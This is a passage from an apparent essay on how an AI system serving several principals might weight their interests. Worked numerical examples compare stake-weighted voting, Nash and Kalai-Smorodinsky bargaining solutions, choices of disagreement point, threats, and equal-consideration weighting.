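*Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* argues that people with unequal votes can still relate as equals if the weights follow their stakes. Some philosophers think unequal votes are always incompatible with equality. The paper cites Kolodny, for example, who holds that a procedure that gives anyone a say should give everyone an equal say. The paper's argument is more convincing when different people have the larger votes on different decisions.

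There is some evidence that people object to equal votes when stakes are unequal. In *When should the majority rule?*, Bor, Mazepus and colleagues gave 690 people in Denmark, Hungary, India, Russia and the United States short stories about groups that disagreed. In one, seven of ten friends wanted sushi and the other three had fish allergies. Participants chose voting 54 per cent of the time when the story didn't mention numbers or stakes, but 23 per cent when a minority had more at stake in this way. The share choosing consensus rose from 25 to 51 per cent. Weighted voting was not an option, so the experiment shows that people want to protect such minorities, but it doesn't show that they want to do so with proportional weights.

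### The theorem

Brighouse and Fleurbaey also argue that proportional votes lead to better outcomes. They consider a majority vote between two options, x and y, in which each person's vote has the weight

|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

Here I(x) measures how well the person's interests fare under x. The function f is concave, so it rises more and more slowly, and an equal gain counts for more if it goes to someone worse off. Prioritarians hold that benefits should count this way, and they rank options by adding up everyone's f(I(x)). By the theorem, if people always vote for the option that serves their interests better, the weighted votes rank every pair of options in the same order as the prioritarian sum.

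Option x beats option y if the people who do better under x have more total weight than the people who do better under y. Since each person's weight is the size of their gain or loss, x wins exactly when the gains from choosing it exceed the losses, which means it has the higher total utility. Because the result follows a single score for each option, these weighted votes can't produce the cycles possible under simple majority voting, where x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x.

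We first apply the rule to Ana, Ben and Chloe without giving priority to the worse off, so f leaves the numbers unchanged.

| Vote | Ana | Ben and Chloe together | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 100 for X | 20 for Y | X |
| X against Z | 50 for X | 14 for Z | X |
| Z against Y | 50 for Z | 6 for Y | Z |

X wins, followed by Z and then Y. Adding up the original points with equal weights gives the same ranking, so weighting votes unequally is a way to give people's interests equal consideration. The stakes should be used to weight votes rather than utilities, however, because a vote shows only which option someone prefers. Ana's utilities, which run from 0 to 100, already reflect her stakes, so multiplying them by her stakes would count those stakes twice.

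Priority for the worse off can change the result. Suppose f is the square root and 0 means the same level of well-being for all three people. The second assumption is new, since so far we have only compared the sizes of their gains. Ana's utilities become 10 for X, 0 for Y and 7.07 for Z, while Ben's and Chloe's each become 0, 3.16 and 2.65. The totals are 10 for X, 6.3 for Y and 12.4 for Z, so Z wins.

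The theorem requires a separate set of weights for each pair of options. Ana has 100 points at stake between X and Y but only 50 between X and Z, and an average would misrepresent her stakes in both votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that this can be tedious, and offer the principle as a guide rather than a ready-made procedure. Software could easily recalculate the weights, but it would need a new estimate of everyone's stakes for each decision.

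Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that knowing the stakes this precisely would not remove the need for a vote, because stakes measure how much a decision matters to someone, not which option is better for them. A city can know that a new bus route matters most to people without cars and still have to ask them where it should go.

### How much stakes can improve a vote

A designer may know people's rankings but have only a rough idea of their stakes. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates* (2024), calculate how much that rough idea helps. They measure how badly a voting rule can fail by its distortion, the total utility of the best option divided by that of the winner, in the worst case over all possible utilities.

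The main example is a proposal in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to allow taller buildings to provide more affordable housing. Suppose 10 per cent of residents are renters who could lose their homes, with 100 points each at stake, and the other 90 per cent are homeowners with 1 point each at stake. Among 100 residents, accepting the proposal is worth 1,000 points and rejecting it is worth 90, but a majority votes to reject it. Accepting would have been about 11 times as good. This ratio grows without limit as the stake of each renter increases, so the distortion of majority voting is unbounded. Distortion is also unbounded for every other deterministic rule, meaning one that picks a winner from people's rankings without using chance.

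If each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stakes, the renters have 1,000 of the 1,090 votes and the proposal passes. With more than two options, we need a stakes function, which turns a person's utilities for all the options into one number. Reasonable choices include the sum of the utilities and their range, which is the gap between the best and worst options. Someone with utilities of 1, 1 and 0 has the same stakes as someone with 1, 0 and 0 if we use the range, but twice the stakes if we use the sum.

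Flanigan and colleagues prove that weighting by the range reduces the distortion of plurality voting, in which the option with the most first choices wins, from unbounded to at most m, the number of options. When everyone's worst option has a utility of zero, each person's stake equals the utility of their first choice. The winner has at least 1/m of the weighted votes, so its supporters get at least 1/m of everyone's combined stakes from it, and no option can be worth more than those combined stakes. In the running example, ordinary plurality voting chooses Y, which is worth 20 points in total, while weighted plurality chooses X, which is worth 100.

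With m options, no deterministic rule that uses rankings and stakes can guarantee a distortion below m − 1, because rankings do not show how much people like their second choices. For example, three equal groups might face four options, each group with a different favourite but the same second choice. Everyone might value that second choice as much as their favourite, or not at all. Stakes are equal in both cases, so reweighting cannot distinguish them. Choosing one group's favourite might achieve only a third of the possible total, but choosing the shared second choice might achieve nothing.

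Stakes help many other deterministic rules much less. A rule that can elect an option nobody ranks first, as most popular rules can, still has unbounded distortion. Randomised rules do better. Without stakes, their distortion grows at least in proportion to m, but Flanigan and colleagues show that a rule called Stable Lottery achieves distortion of order √m with stakes. No randomised rule can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor, at least when the stakes function doubles whenever all of a person's utilities double.

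Even rough estimates of stakes are useful. If some people's stakes are overstated by a factor of up to δ, the bound on the distortion rises by at most a factor of δ. In the housing example, the city could overstate the homeowners' stakes elevenfold and the proposal would still pass, by 1,000 votes to 990. All these results assume that the goal is to maximize total utility. They show how well weighting by stakes serves that goal, but they don't justify the goal itself.

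### Three ways to weight the votes of those affected

In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) compare three criteria. They favour independent proportionality, under which a person's weight depends only on how much the decision at hand affects them relative to everyone else. Goodin and Tanasoca's equal quantum criterion gives everybody the same total voting power to divide among all the decisions that affect them. The third criterion is Brighouse and Fleurbaey's, which Angell and Huseby call prioritarian.

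These criteria lead to three different choices for Ana, Ben and Chloe. The table assumes that this is their only decision and again uses the square root for the prioritarian criterion.

| Criterion | Ana's weight in X against Z | Ben's and Chloe's weights, each | Choice from all three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent proportionality | 50 | 7 | X |
| Equal quantum | 1 | 1 | Y |
| Prioritarian | 2.93 | 2.65 | Z |

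Angell and Huseby reject the equal quantum criterion because it equalises votes without regard to how those votes affect people's lives. They imagine Albert, a voter in France, and Brita, a voter in Sweden, who both fall in love with Australians and so gain an interest in Australia's border rules. France is the more powerful country, so Albert already has more power over the world. To equalise their totals, Australia would have to give him a smaller vote than Brita, even though its rules affect them equally. This is a good objection to counting influence over the whole world, but it is weaker for a single AI system whose fixed group of principals all divide their votes among the same decisions.

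Their main objection to the prioritarian criterion only partly applies. They take it to measure a person's stakes by how far that person's position falls short of what justice requires. Someone barely affected by a decision could then outvote someone whose life plans depended on it, merely by being slightly worse off than justice requires. But in Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem, the weights depend on how much the decision changes people's interests, so a slight effect normally carries little weight.

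Angell and Huseby also describe how the criterion could defeat its own purpose. A badly off voter might support a candidate whose policies made that voter even worse off, and then use the resulting larger vote to re-elect the candidate. This cannot happen under the theorem's assumption that people vote for what serves their interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that people make mistakes, and rely on well-informed public discussion to reduce them.

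### Measuring stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes by human flourishing, and say that feeling strongly about an issue does not entitle anyone to extra power. A fish allergy would therefore count for more than a dislike of sushi, even if both people felt equally strongly. They think a theory of justice should determine which interests matter and how much priority to give the worse off.

Angell and Huseby object that people disagree about justice and should settle that disagreement democratically. A designer who builds one theory of justice into the votes has already decided part of the disagreement against those who reject the theory. This problem is serious, but their own criterion has it too. They base votes on personal autonomy, give more weight to the autonomy of people who have little of it, and exclude offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others. Some voters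 would dispute each of these moral judgements.

*The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026) applies stakes to systems of several interacting agents and meets a similar difficulty. A decision is authorised if the people who consent to it hold a large enough share of the total stakes. Farzulla stresses that stakes must first be put on a common scale, and that mistakenly recording someone's stakes as zero removes their right to consent. Flanigan and colleagues' result about errors does not cover this mistake, because zero multiplied by any finite factor is still zero.

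Institutions that already use unequal votes usually rely on a simple substitute for stakes. *Voting Rights, Agenda Control and Information Aggregation* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and colleagues, 2022) lists shareholders, who vote according to their shares; creditors, who vote according to what they are owed; and the member countries of the International Monetary Fund. These figures are easy to check, but they can differ greatly from stakes in Brighouse and Fleurbaey's sense. A small shareholder whose pension depends on a company may have more at stake than a rich one with ten times as many shares.

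Weighting by stakes can also reward expensive tastes. Suppose Ana's 100 points for X reflect a taste for luxury that she deliberately cultivated, so that nothing cheaper satisfies her. If we measure stakes by her preferences, she has gained voting power by becoming harder to please. Angell and Huseby report that Goodin and Tanasoca compare having many interests to having expensive tastes, which would be a reason not to give people extra votes for having more interests. Measuring flourishing instead of preferences would reduce the problem, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, egalitarians disagree about how far people's own choices should affect their fair share. The expensive-tastes argument is also weaker for interests people didn't choose, such as those that come from a fish allergy.

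Some of those affected, such as young children and future generations, cannot vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would keep these people's share of power and give it to trustees who are likely to represent them well. In a hospital's AI system, an unconscious patient's interests would likewise keep their full weight, and someone else would speak for the patient.

### A principal who always wins

In the vote between X and Y, Ana has 100 of the 120 votes, so Ben and Chloe cannot change the result even if they vote together. The theorem makes people's voting weights proportional to their stakes, but not their chances of affecting the result. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept this and note that the difference shrinks in large electorates, but an AI system that serves three people has a small electorate.

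One worry is that rich people would dominate, because they own more things that a decision can affect. Angell and Huseby reply that the amount of money at stake is an unreliable measure of how strong an interest is. A billionaire might lose millions on an investment and live just as before, while a few poor people might lose a place their way of life depends on. The votes of the billionaire's opponents also add up.

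This reply does not help Ben and Chloe if Ana's stakes really are ten times theirs in every decision. Independent proportionality sets the weights for each decision without regard to earlier ones, so Ana would win every time they both opposed her. A prioritarian measure that included what each person had already received could give Ben and Chloe more weight as they fell further behind.

As another safeguard, Farzulla's rule allows decisions to require more than a simple majority of the stakes. Ana holds about 83 per cent of the stakes in the choice between X and Y. If a decision needed 90 per cent, she would have to persuade Ben or Chloe, though she could still block anything they proposed. In its strict form, Farzulla's axiom requires the consent of everyone affected, so Chloe's veto would be as strong as Ana's regardless of the size of their stakes.

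### Voting systems that reveal stakes

Ordinary elections already reveal stakes to some extent, because people who care little often stay at home. Brighouse and Fleurbaey give the example of a 40 per cent minority with high stakes. If everyone in the minority votes, it wins whenever turnout among the other 60 per cent is below two thirds. Other voting systems make people choose more deliberately where to use their influence.

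With storable votes, people can save votes from one decision to use on another. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) describes a group of 55 people who want to pass three proposals and a group of 45 who oppose them all. On the third proposal, each supporter has 1 point at stake and each opponent has 3, so rejecting it is worth 135 points and passing it only 55, but it passes under simple majority voting. Trading votes would not help the minority, because the majority has no reason to trade when it already wins everything. But if everyone has three votes to distribute across the proposals, the minority can put all 135 of its votes on the third and win, unless the majority moves enough votes from the other two to outvote it.

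In Casella and colleagues' experiments, minorities won about as often as the theory predicted, with little or no loss in total benefit. Participants did not always cast the theoretically best number of votes, but they consistently cast more when they had more at stake. This is encouraging because the best strategy is very hard to calculate.

Flanigan and colleagues analyse a system in which people divide their influence among several elections held at the same time. Each voter chooses a weight for each election, and the squares of a voter's weights can add up to at most 1. Suppose someone has 3 points at stake in one election and 4 in another, and believes that doubling a weight doubles the chance of changing the result. Their best weights are 0.6 and 0.8, in the same ratio as the stakes. If the weights themselves had to add up to 1, they would do best to put all their weight on the second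 election.

Such a budget could help Ana if Ben and Chloe had other priorities. Suppose a second decision reverses the stakes, mattering ten times as much to each of them as to her. Ana would give the first decision a weight of nearly 1, while Ben and Chloe would each give it less than 0.1, and X would win. But if every decision mattered ten times as much to Ana, all three would divide their budgets the same way, and the budgets would not reflect her higher stakes. A budget shows how one person's stakes compare across decisions, but not how they compare with another person's. It therefore comes closer to Goodin and Tanasoca's equal quantum than to Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle.

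Flanigan and colleagues prove that the distortion in each election is at most δm², where δ is now the largest ratio between any two voters' overall stakes. They suggest choosing the elections so that these are roughly equal, for example by combining a decision about public transport with one about which potholes to repair. This becomes difficult with more groups because one person can belong to several, such as a driver who lives beside a proposed bus stop. Whoever chose the list of decisions would have considerable power over the results.

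Money offers a way to compare stakes between people. *Voting Squared*, by Posner and Weyl, proposes quadratic voting for democratic politics. The price of votes is the square of the number bought, so one vote costs 1 unit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Because each additional vote costs more than the last, someone who cares twice as much about the result will buy twice as many votes, provided that an extra vote is equally likely to be decisive for everyone. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014) shows that this condition fails when voters act strategically, but that the system still becomes efficient as the number of voters grows.

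Efficiency in this sense measures people's interests by how much they will pay. Flanigan and colleagues object that money is worth more to poorer voters, so the votes they buy understate their stakes. If two people care equally about a decision but a dollar matters ten times as much to one of them, that person will buy only a tenth as many votes.

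## Weights that reflect bargaining power

A principal who could do nearly as well without the others can demand more from them, regardless of how much anyone has at stake. For example, if Ben could get 6 points by running his own small system, he would have no reason to share one that gave him 3. Bargaining theory studies how such alternatives affect what people agree to. Its best-known rule gives each person a weight as a by-product, and these weights can differ greatly from weights based on stakes.

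### Nash's bargaining solution

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) considers two people who can cooperate in several ways that benefit them both. If they reach no agreement, each gets a fallback, and the two fallbacks together are called the disagreement point. An agreement needs both people's consent, so either can bring about the disagreement point by refusing.

Economists use bargaining theory both to predict what negotiators will agree to and to advise an arbitrator (Kıbrıs, 2008, *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*). An AI system that acts for several people is more like the arbitrator, so its designer has to defend the theory's axioms as fair or sensible, not only as realistic.

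The modern version has four axioms. The first is that the agreement must be Pareto-optimal. Symmetry requires equal utilities whenever swapping the people would leave the problem unchanged. Scale invariance means that multiplying someone's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which option wins. Contraction independence means that removing losing options doesn't change which option wins.

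Only one rule satisfies all four. Among the options that give everyone at least their fallback, it picks the one with the largest product of gains:

(Ana's utility − her fallback) × (Ben's utility − his fallback) × (Chloe's utility − her fallback)

Suppose all three fallbacks are 0. The product is 0 for X, because Ben and Chloe gain nothing, and 0 for Y, because Ana gains nothing. For Z it is 50 × 7 × 7 = 2,450. No lottery over the three options gives a higher product, so the rule picks Z.

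Nash's proof for two people starts by rescaling their utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the option with the largest product is (1, 1). No available option can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. Nash can therefore enclose all the options in a larger, symmetric set with one edge along the line where the utilities sum to 2. In the larger set, symmetry and Pareto optimality leave (1, 1) as the only possible choice. Contraction independence then requires the same choice from the original set.

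### Weights as a result of the bargain

The same rescaling shows which weights the solution implies. Dividing Ana's utilities by 50 and the others' by 7 makes everyone's gain from Z equal to 1. The weighted sum

(1/50 × Ana's utility) + (1/7 × Ben's utility) + (1/7 × Chloe's utility)

is then 2 for X, 2.86 for Y and 3 for Z. So the Nash solution does maximise a weighted sum, with each person's weight inversely proportional to what that person gains. One extra point would increase Ana's gain by 2 per cent but Ben's by about 14 per cent, and the product responds to these percentages.

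Harsanyi's theorem leaves a designer to choose the weights before the system compares any options. Nobody can know the weights that reflect bargaining power until they have found the bargaining solution, and those weights would usually change if the options or fallbacks did.

In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack have nine small objects between them and no money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5, so the implied weights are 1/12 and 1/5. Each object goes to the person for whom its weighted value is higher. For instance, Jack gets the ball even though it is worth 2 points to Bill and only 1 to him, because 1/5 is more than 2/12.

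These weights also make everyone's weighted gain the same. Matveenko's *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights, and implementation of the Nash bargaining solution* credits Lloyd Shapley with showing in 1969 that the solution is in this sense both utilitarian and egalitarian. The gains are equal only after weighting, since Ana gets 50 points and Ben gets 7.

The rule avoids the problem of scale. If someone multiplied Ben's column by 1,000, his implied weight would be a thousandth as large and Z would still win. But like the method of Alamdari and colleagues, it does this by ignoring how large one person's gain is compared with another's.

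Now suppose that Ben's fallback rises to 6 because he can run his own system. He will refuse X, which gives him nothing. With a lottery that has a chance p of Y and otherwise gives Z, the product of gains is

50(1 − p) × (1 + 3p) × (7 + 3p)

which is largest when p is about 0.41. The solution is therefore about a 41 per cent chance of Y and a 59 per cent chance of Z. Ana's expected utility falls from 50 to about 29, while Ben's and Chloe's each rise from 7 to about 8.2. Without lotteries, the rule would still pick Z.

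Ben now gains only about 2.2 points from the agreement, so his implied weight rises from about 7 times Ana's to 13 times. Chloe's weight falls to less than 4 times Ana's, but Chloe ends up better off because Ben wants the same things she does. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) point out in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, someone who has little to gain from agreement is generally in a strong bargaining position.

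### Explicit bargaining power

Some people may also have more power than their fallbacks suggest. The asymmetric Nash solution allows for this by raising each person's gain to a power before multiplying:

(Ana's gain)^a × (Ben's gain)^b × (Chloe's gain)^c

The exponents a, b and c add up to 1. Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed this family of rules in 1972. In *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, Kalai (1977) characterised the rules that remain when we drop Nash's symmetry axiom. Each person's implied weight is now their exponent divided by their gain.

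With all fallbacks at 0, the solution is Z as long as Ana's exponent is between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.6, the solution is a 20 per cent chance of X and an 80 per cent chance of Z. As her exponent approaches 1, so does the probability of X, and Ben and Chloe are left with their fallbacks. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) derives the same limit for a bargain between humans and an AI. When the AI has nearly all the power, the agreement approaches the best terms for the AI that humans would still accept.

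Kalai also showed that unequal exponents have the same effect as extra copies of a person. Someone with an exponent of 2/3 does as well against one opponent as two identical people would with equal exponents. Ben and Chloe are in effect two copies of one person, so together they have an exponent of 2/3 against Ana's 1/3. A designer who treated them as a single party might raise Ana's exponent to 1/2. Z still wins here, but in general it matters whether a company with a thousand employees counts as one principal or a thousand.

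Patience is one source of exponents. Suppose two people take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and each refusal multiplies the pie's value to them by some factor below 1. Garrido-Merchán (2026) calculates in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the first proposer gets two thirds of the pie if the factor is 0.5. If it is 0.99, the first proposer gets only 50.25 per cent, which is close to Nash's equal split. When one person is more patient than the other, the division instead approaches an asymmetric solution that favours the more patient person.

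Economists often use unequal exponents without this justification. Anbarci and Sun (2012) observe in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions* that models of job search and of money commonly give the two sides different exponents while assuming that they are equally patient, although the result about patience would then make the exponents equal. An AI designer could easily make a similar mistake. A system that decides in milliseconds involves no waiting, so its designer would need another reason for unequal exponents.

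### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Contraction independence is the most disputed of Nash's axioms. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced it in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* and obtained a different rule. Their rule depends on each person's aspiration, which is the most that person could get while everyone else still received at least their fallback. The rule gives everyone the same fraction of the distance from their fallback to their aspiration, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

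With fallbacks of 0, Ana's aspiration is 100 and Ben's and Chloe's are 10 each. The rule selects a lottery with a one-in-six chance of X and a five-in-six chance of Z. Ana expects 58.3 points and Ben and Chloe expect 5.83 each, so everyone expects 58.3 per cent of their aspiration.

If X becomes unavailable, Nash's rule still chooses Z. But Ana's aspiration falls to 50, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule changes to a 23 per cent chance of Y and a 77 per cent chance of Z, which gives her only 38.5 points. Whether that is fair depends on whether losing her best option should weaken Ana's claim to a good compromise. Kalai and Smorodinsky's replacement axiom, individual monotonicity, supports the view that it should. It requires that if new options become available and nobody else's aspiration changes, the person whose opportunities have improved must not end up worse off. Nash's rule violates this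 axiom. But a rule that relies on aspirations gives people a reason to list extravagant options.

Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule both favour people who are comfortable with risk. Kıbrıs describes the European Union negotiating with a candidate country over a tariff between 0 and 1, which the country wants to be high. If neither side minds risk, both rules set the tariff at 0.5. If the country becomes risk-averse, so that its utility is the square root of the tariff, Nash's rule sets it at about 0.33 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule at 0.38. A cautious principal would lose influence in the same way, even though caution has no obvious bearing on what anyone deserves.

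### Choosing a disagreement point

When two firms negotiate, we can usually find out what each would do if the talks failed, but it is much less clear what "no agreement" means for a system that already serves everyone. Garrido-Merchán notes that designers of learning systems have to specify each party's fallback but usually leave it implicit.

Some technical problems have a natural fallback when bargaining fails. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) builds on earlier work that treats the tasks a model is learning as parties bargaining over the next update to its parameters. If there is no agreement, the parameters stay as they are. Decisions about people have no equivalent fallback, because refusing to decide who gets a hospital bed still leaves someone without it.

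One possible starting point for bargaining is the worst that everyone else could do to a person. Its appeal is that nobody could object that an agreement left them worse off than they might otherwise have been. But in a large group, it means imagining that everyone else cooperates to make one person's life as terrible as possible, and using that as the baseline for deciding what that person is owed.

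A world with no people fails as the fallback if even one person would prefer it to any other world, although it seems more neutral. That person would refuse every alternative, so the rule would have to select the empty world.

A proposed repair sets each person's fallback by looking at smaller groups. It applies the same method to every group with one person missing, and to the smaller groups within those. Each person's fallback is the worst result they would get from any of the bargains with one person missing, and everyone then bargains from there. Suppose nine people care only about their own existence and a tenth wants as few people as possible to exist. Under this rule, each of the nine has a 90 per cent chance of existing, which is far better than an empty world but still lower than it would be without the tenth person's hostility. A designer might reasonably prefer to ignore such preferences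 about other people's lives.

The repair isn't neutral between ordinary principals either. One version sets each principal's fallback at what they would get if the system ignored their preferences, which avoids having to imagine a world without them. If the system ignored Ben, it would still choose Z as a compromise between Ana and Chloe, so Ben would still get 7. Chloe would also get 7, for the same reason. But if the system ignored Ana, it would choose Y and she would get 0. The method therefore penalises Ana because nobody else shares her preferences.

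Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider other possible disagreement points in a paper about one person who is unsure which moral theory is true, where the theories are the bargainers. The disagreement point could be the worst available result for each party, or the expected result of letting a randomly chosen party decide. The table applies Nash's rule to Ana, Ben and Chloe with five disagreement points. One of these points uses the dominated option W from earlier, which is worth 50 to Ana and −10 to each of the others.

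| What happens without agreement | Fallbacks (Ana, Ben, Chloe) | Nash solution | Ana expects | Ben and Chloe each expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets anything | 0, 0, 0 | Z | 50 | 7 |
| Ben runs his own system | 0, 6, 0 | 41% Y, 59% Z | 29.3 | 8.2 |
| A random person decides | 33.3, 6.7, 6.7 | 19% Y, 81% Z | 40.7 | 7.6 |
| Each gets their worst result, including W | 0, −10, −10 | 14% X, 86% Z | 57.1 | 6 |
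| Each gets their worst result from a smaller bargain | 0, 7, 7 | 67% Y, 33% Z | 16.7 | 9 |

Ana can expect anything from 17 to 57 points, although nobody's preferences about X, Y and Z have changed. To deal with options like W, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose considering only Pareto-optimal options when looking for the worst result. This would restore Z in the fourth row but would not help a designer choose between the other rows.

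A default can also prevent any compromise. If the group gets Y unless it agrees on something else, Ben and Chloe already have their favourite option and will refuse to compromise, so Ana gets nothing. The same problem arises when people share a budget and, by default, each spends an equal part of it as they like. If everyone has a favourite project that suits them very well, they may all prefer this default to any joint plan. Making the default "nothing gets funded" produces more agreement, but some people would rather have kept their own share.

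The result also depends on how many decisions the parties settle at once. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's cases, two parties disagree about two choices, and each cares far more about a different one. If they bargain over the choices separately, Nash's rule settles each one by a coin toss, and both parties can expect 0 points. If they bargain over both choices together, each party gets its way on the choice it cares about more, and both receive 9 points. This is a good reason for an AI system to bargain over general policies instead of individual requests. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this dependence as a weakness of the method, since nobody can bargain over every future decision at once. They tentatively prefer maximising a suitably normalised weighted sum.

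Simulating a negotiation also requires choosing a fallback. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a language model to list everyone involved in a situation and the possible ways to handle it, then work out what they would consent to as rational negotiators. The answer will depend on what the model assumes each person would do if the talks broke down.

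### Threats

Under Nash's rule, people can gain by making somebody else's fallback worse. Suppose Chloe finds a way to make Ana lose 50 points if they fail to agree, without losing any herself. Ana's fallback drops from 0 to −50, and the solution changes from Z to about a 56 per cent chance of Y and a 44 per cent chance of Z. Ana now expects 22 points instead of 50, while Chloe expects 8.7 instead of 7. Chloe never has to carry out the threat, but she has a reason to put effort into making it believable.

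Nash's original theory avoided this problem by assuming that neither person could affect the other without consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cases in which threats play a role. Later solutions for larger groups give threats a larger role. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a forum post, describes a method that calculates everyone's payoff from hypothetical contests between two coalitions. Each coalition tries to maximise its own utility minus the other's, so lowering the other's utility by one point is worth as much as gaining one.

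This may describe a real conflict well, but it is a poor basis for a system meant to serve everyone. The designer could instead fix the fallbacks in advance and ignore any later change that someone makes to harm others. That would remove the incentive inside the system, but it would not stop Chloe from actually hurting Ana if Chloe disliked the outcome.

### How power turns into weights in politics and markets

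Economists have found several other ways in which power becomes a weight in a sum. One is common agency, in which several principals separately offer rewards to the same agent. Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman applied it to lobbying in *Protection for Sale* (1994). In their model, a government cares about both its citizens' total welfare and political contributions, and each organised interest group offers a contribution that depends on the policy the government adopts.

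In the equilibrium they study, an organised group's contribution rises by a dollar whenever a change of policy is worth an extra dollar to its members. If the government values a dollar of general welfare at a, it therefore acts as though it were maximising

(1 + a) × (welfare of organised groups) + a × (welfare of everyone else)

Suppose Ben and Chloe organise, Ana does not, and the points are amounts of money. If a is 1, the government gives Ben and Chloe twice Ana's weight and still chooses X, because Ana has much more at stake. It switches to Z when a falls below about 0.39 and to Y when a falls below about 0.14. Nobody in this model intends to give some citizens a larger weight. A developer that cared about both its users and its revenue could favour its best-organised customers in the same way.

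Markets have implicit weights too. Takashi Negishi proved in 1960 that, under standard assumptions, the outcome of a competitive market maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Each person's weight is the inverse of how much utility an extra dollar gives them. Because an extra dollar usually gives rich people less utility, they get larger weights. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, someone who consumes a hundred times as much as another person has a hundred times the weight.

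Some economic models of climate change use Negishi weights for regions of the world. Without them, the policy that maximizes total utility would include large transfers from rich regions to poor ones, which the modellers consider unrealistic or outside the question they are studying. The weights prevent this by making a dollar count equally in every region. They are therefore useful for predicting what a market would do, but using them to recommend a policy means accepting the existing distribution of wealth.

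Payment can set the weights directly. Paul Dütting and colleagues designed auctions in which advertisers bid for influence over AI-generated text. Each advertiser has its own language model, which gives a probability for every possible next word. The auction can average these probabilities in proportion to the bids. If an airline bids 3 and a hotel bids 1, the airline's model gets three quarters of the weight. Weighting by bid is reasonable for an advertisement that two companies have agreed to share, but in a system that gave medical or political advice, it would let wealthier bidders buy more influence over what readers were told.

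### Whether a system should respect bargaining power

The main practical argument for weights that reflect bargaining power is that powerful parties can leave. With equal weights on the original points, a shared system chooses X, and Ben gets nothing. If he can get 6 points alone, he will not take part. When the principals are companies or countries, leaving may mean racing to build a rival AI system, with less time to make it safe. Parties that leave also lose the benefits of sharing a system. According to *values handshakes*, a forum page on such mergers, parties that merged their goals into one system would no longer need to trade with one another and could present a united front to outsiders.

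This argument only supports giving Ben enough to keep him in the system. That requires more than 6, and Z already gives him 7. Nash's rule goes further and takes another 21 points from Ana in expectation. A designer who only wants everyone to stay could treat the fallbacks as minimum requirements and choose among the remaining options on other grounds, such as stakes. Ben might hold out for more than the minimum, but he has less reason to try if the system is known to follow a fixed rule.

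The argument also doesn't help people who cannot leave. The residents in LaCroix's example of predictive policing cannot opt out of being policed, and a patient who will die without treatment has a very poor fallback. Such people would accept almost anything, so they tend to get less under Nash's rule.

John Rawls thought that bargaining power was irrelevant to justice. In *Justice as Fairness*, he denied that "To persons according to their threat advantage" could be the basis of political justice (cited in Otsuka, 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*). "Threat advantage" covers political power, wealth and natural talents as well as threats in the usual sense. Rawls held that a fair agreement must exclude advantages that people have accumulated through history and luck, and he measured the gains from cooperation against an equal division, whatever people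 already owned.

David Gauthier defended bargaining in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that morality is worth accepting for people who don't care about one another only if each of them does better under it than they could alone. Someone who contributes a lot and needs little from the others would have no reason to accept terms that ignored this. Gauthier's rule minimises the largest concession anyone makes, measured as a proportion of what that person could have gained. For Ana, Ben and Chloe this gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky lottery, in which each of them concedes 41.7 per cent.

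Gauthier, however, excluded any advantage that people gained by making others worse off, so Chloe's threat against Ana would not count. Ben's ability to run his own system would count if he had not acquired it at someone else's expense. Rawls would still ask whether Ben owed it to inherited wealth or to luck. Gauthier's restriction deals well with coercion, but it lets people who start out with more keep their advantage in every later bargain.

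## Weights that give principals equal standing

Many people would say that nobody should count for more because they are richer or could manage well alone. Equal weights are the obvious way to ensure this, but they can express either of two ideals. Equal consideration counts equal-sized interests equally, whoever has them. Equal say gives each principal the same influence on the decision, whatever they have at stake. The two ideals favour different options for Ana, Ben and Chloe, and equal say gives yet another answer if Ben and Chloe count as one group.

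| Ideal | Scale | Weights (Ana, Ben, Chloe) | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal consideration | Original points | 1, 1, 1 | 100 | 20 | 64 | X |
| Equal say per person | 0 to 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.9 | Y |
| Equal say per group | 0 to 1 | 1, ½, ½ | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | Z |

### The argument for equal consideration

John Stuart Mill credited Jeremy Bentham with the rule that everybody should count for one and nobody for more than one. Peter Singer, in *Practical Ethics* (1979), argues that an interest matters equally no matter whose it is. A pain of a given intensity is as bad for Ben as for Ana. Anyone who gives Ben's pain extra weight has to point to a relevant difference between them, and the fact that the pain is Ben's is not a relevant difference.

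Counting interests equally can mean treating people unequally. Singer imagines a rescuer with two doses of morphine and two earthquake victims, one in agony with a crushed leg and the other in slight pain from a gashed thigh. Equal treatment would mean one dose each, but even the second dose would relieve more pain if given to the person with the crushed leg, so equal consideration means giving that person both.

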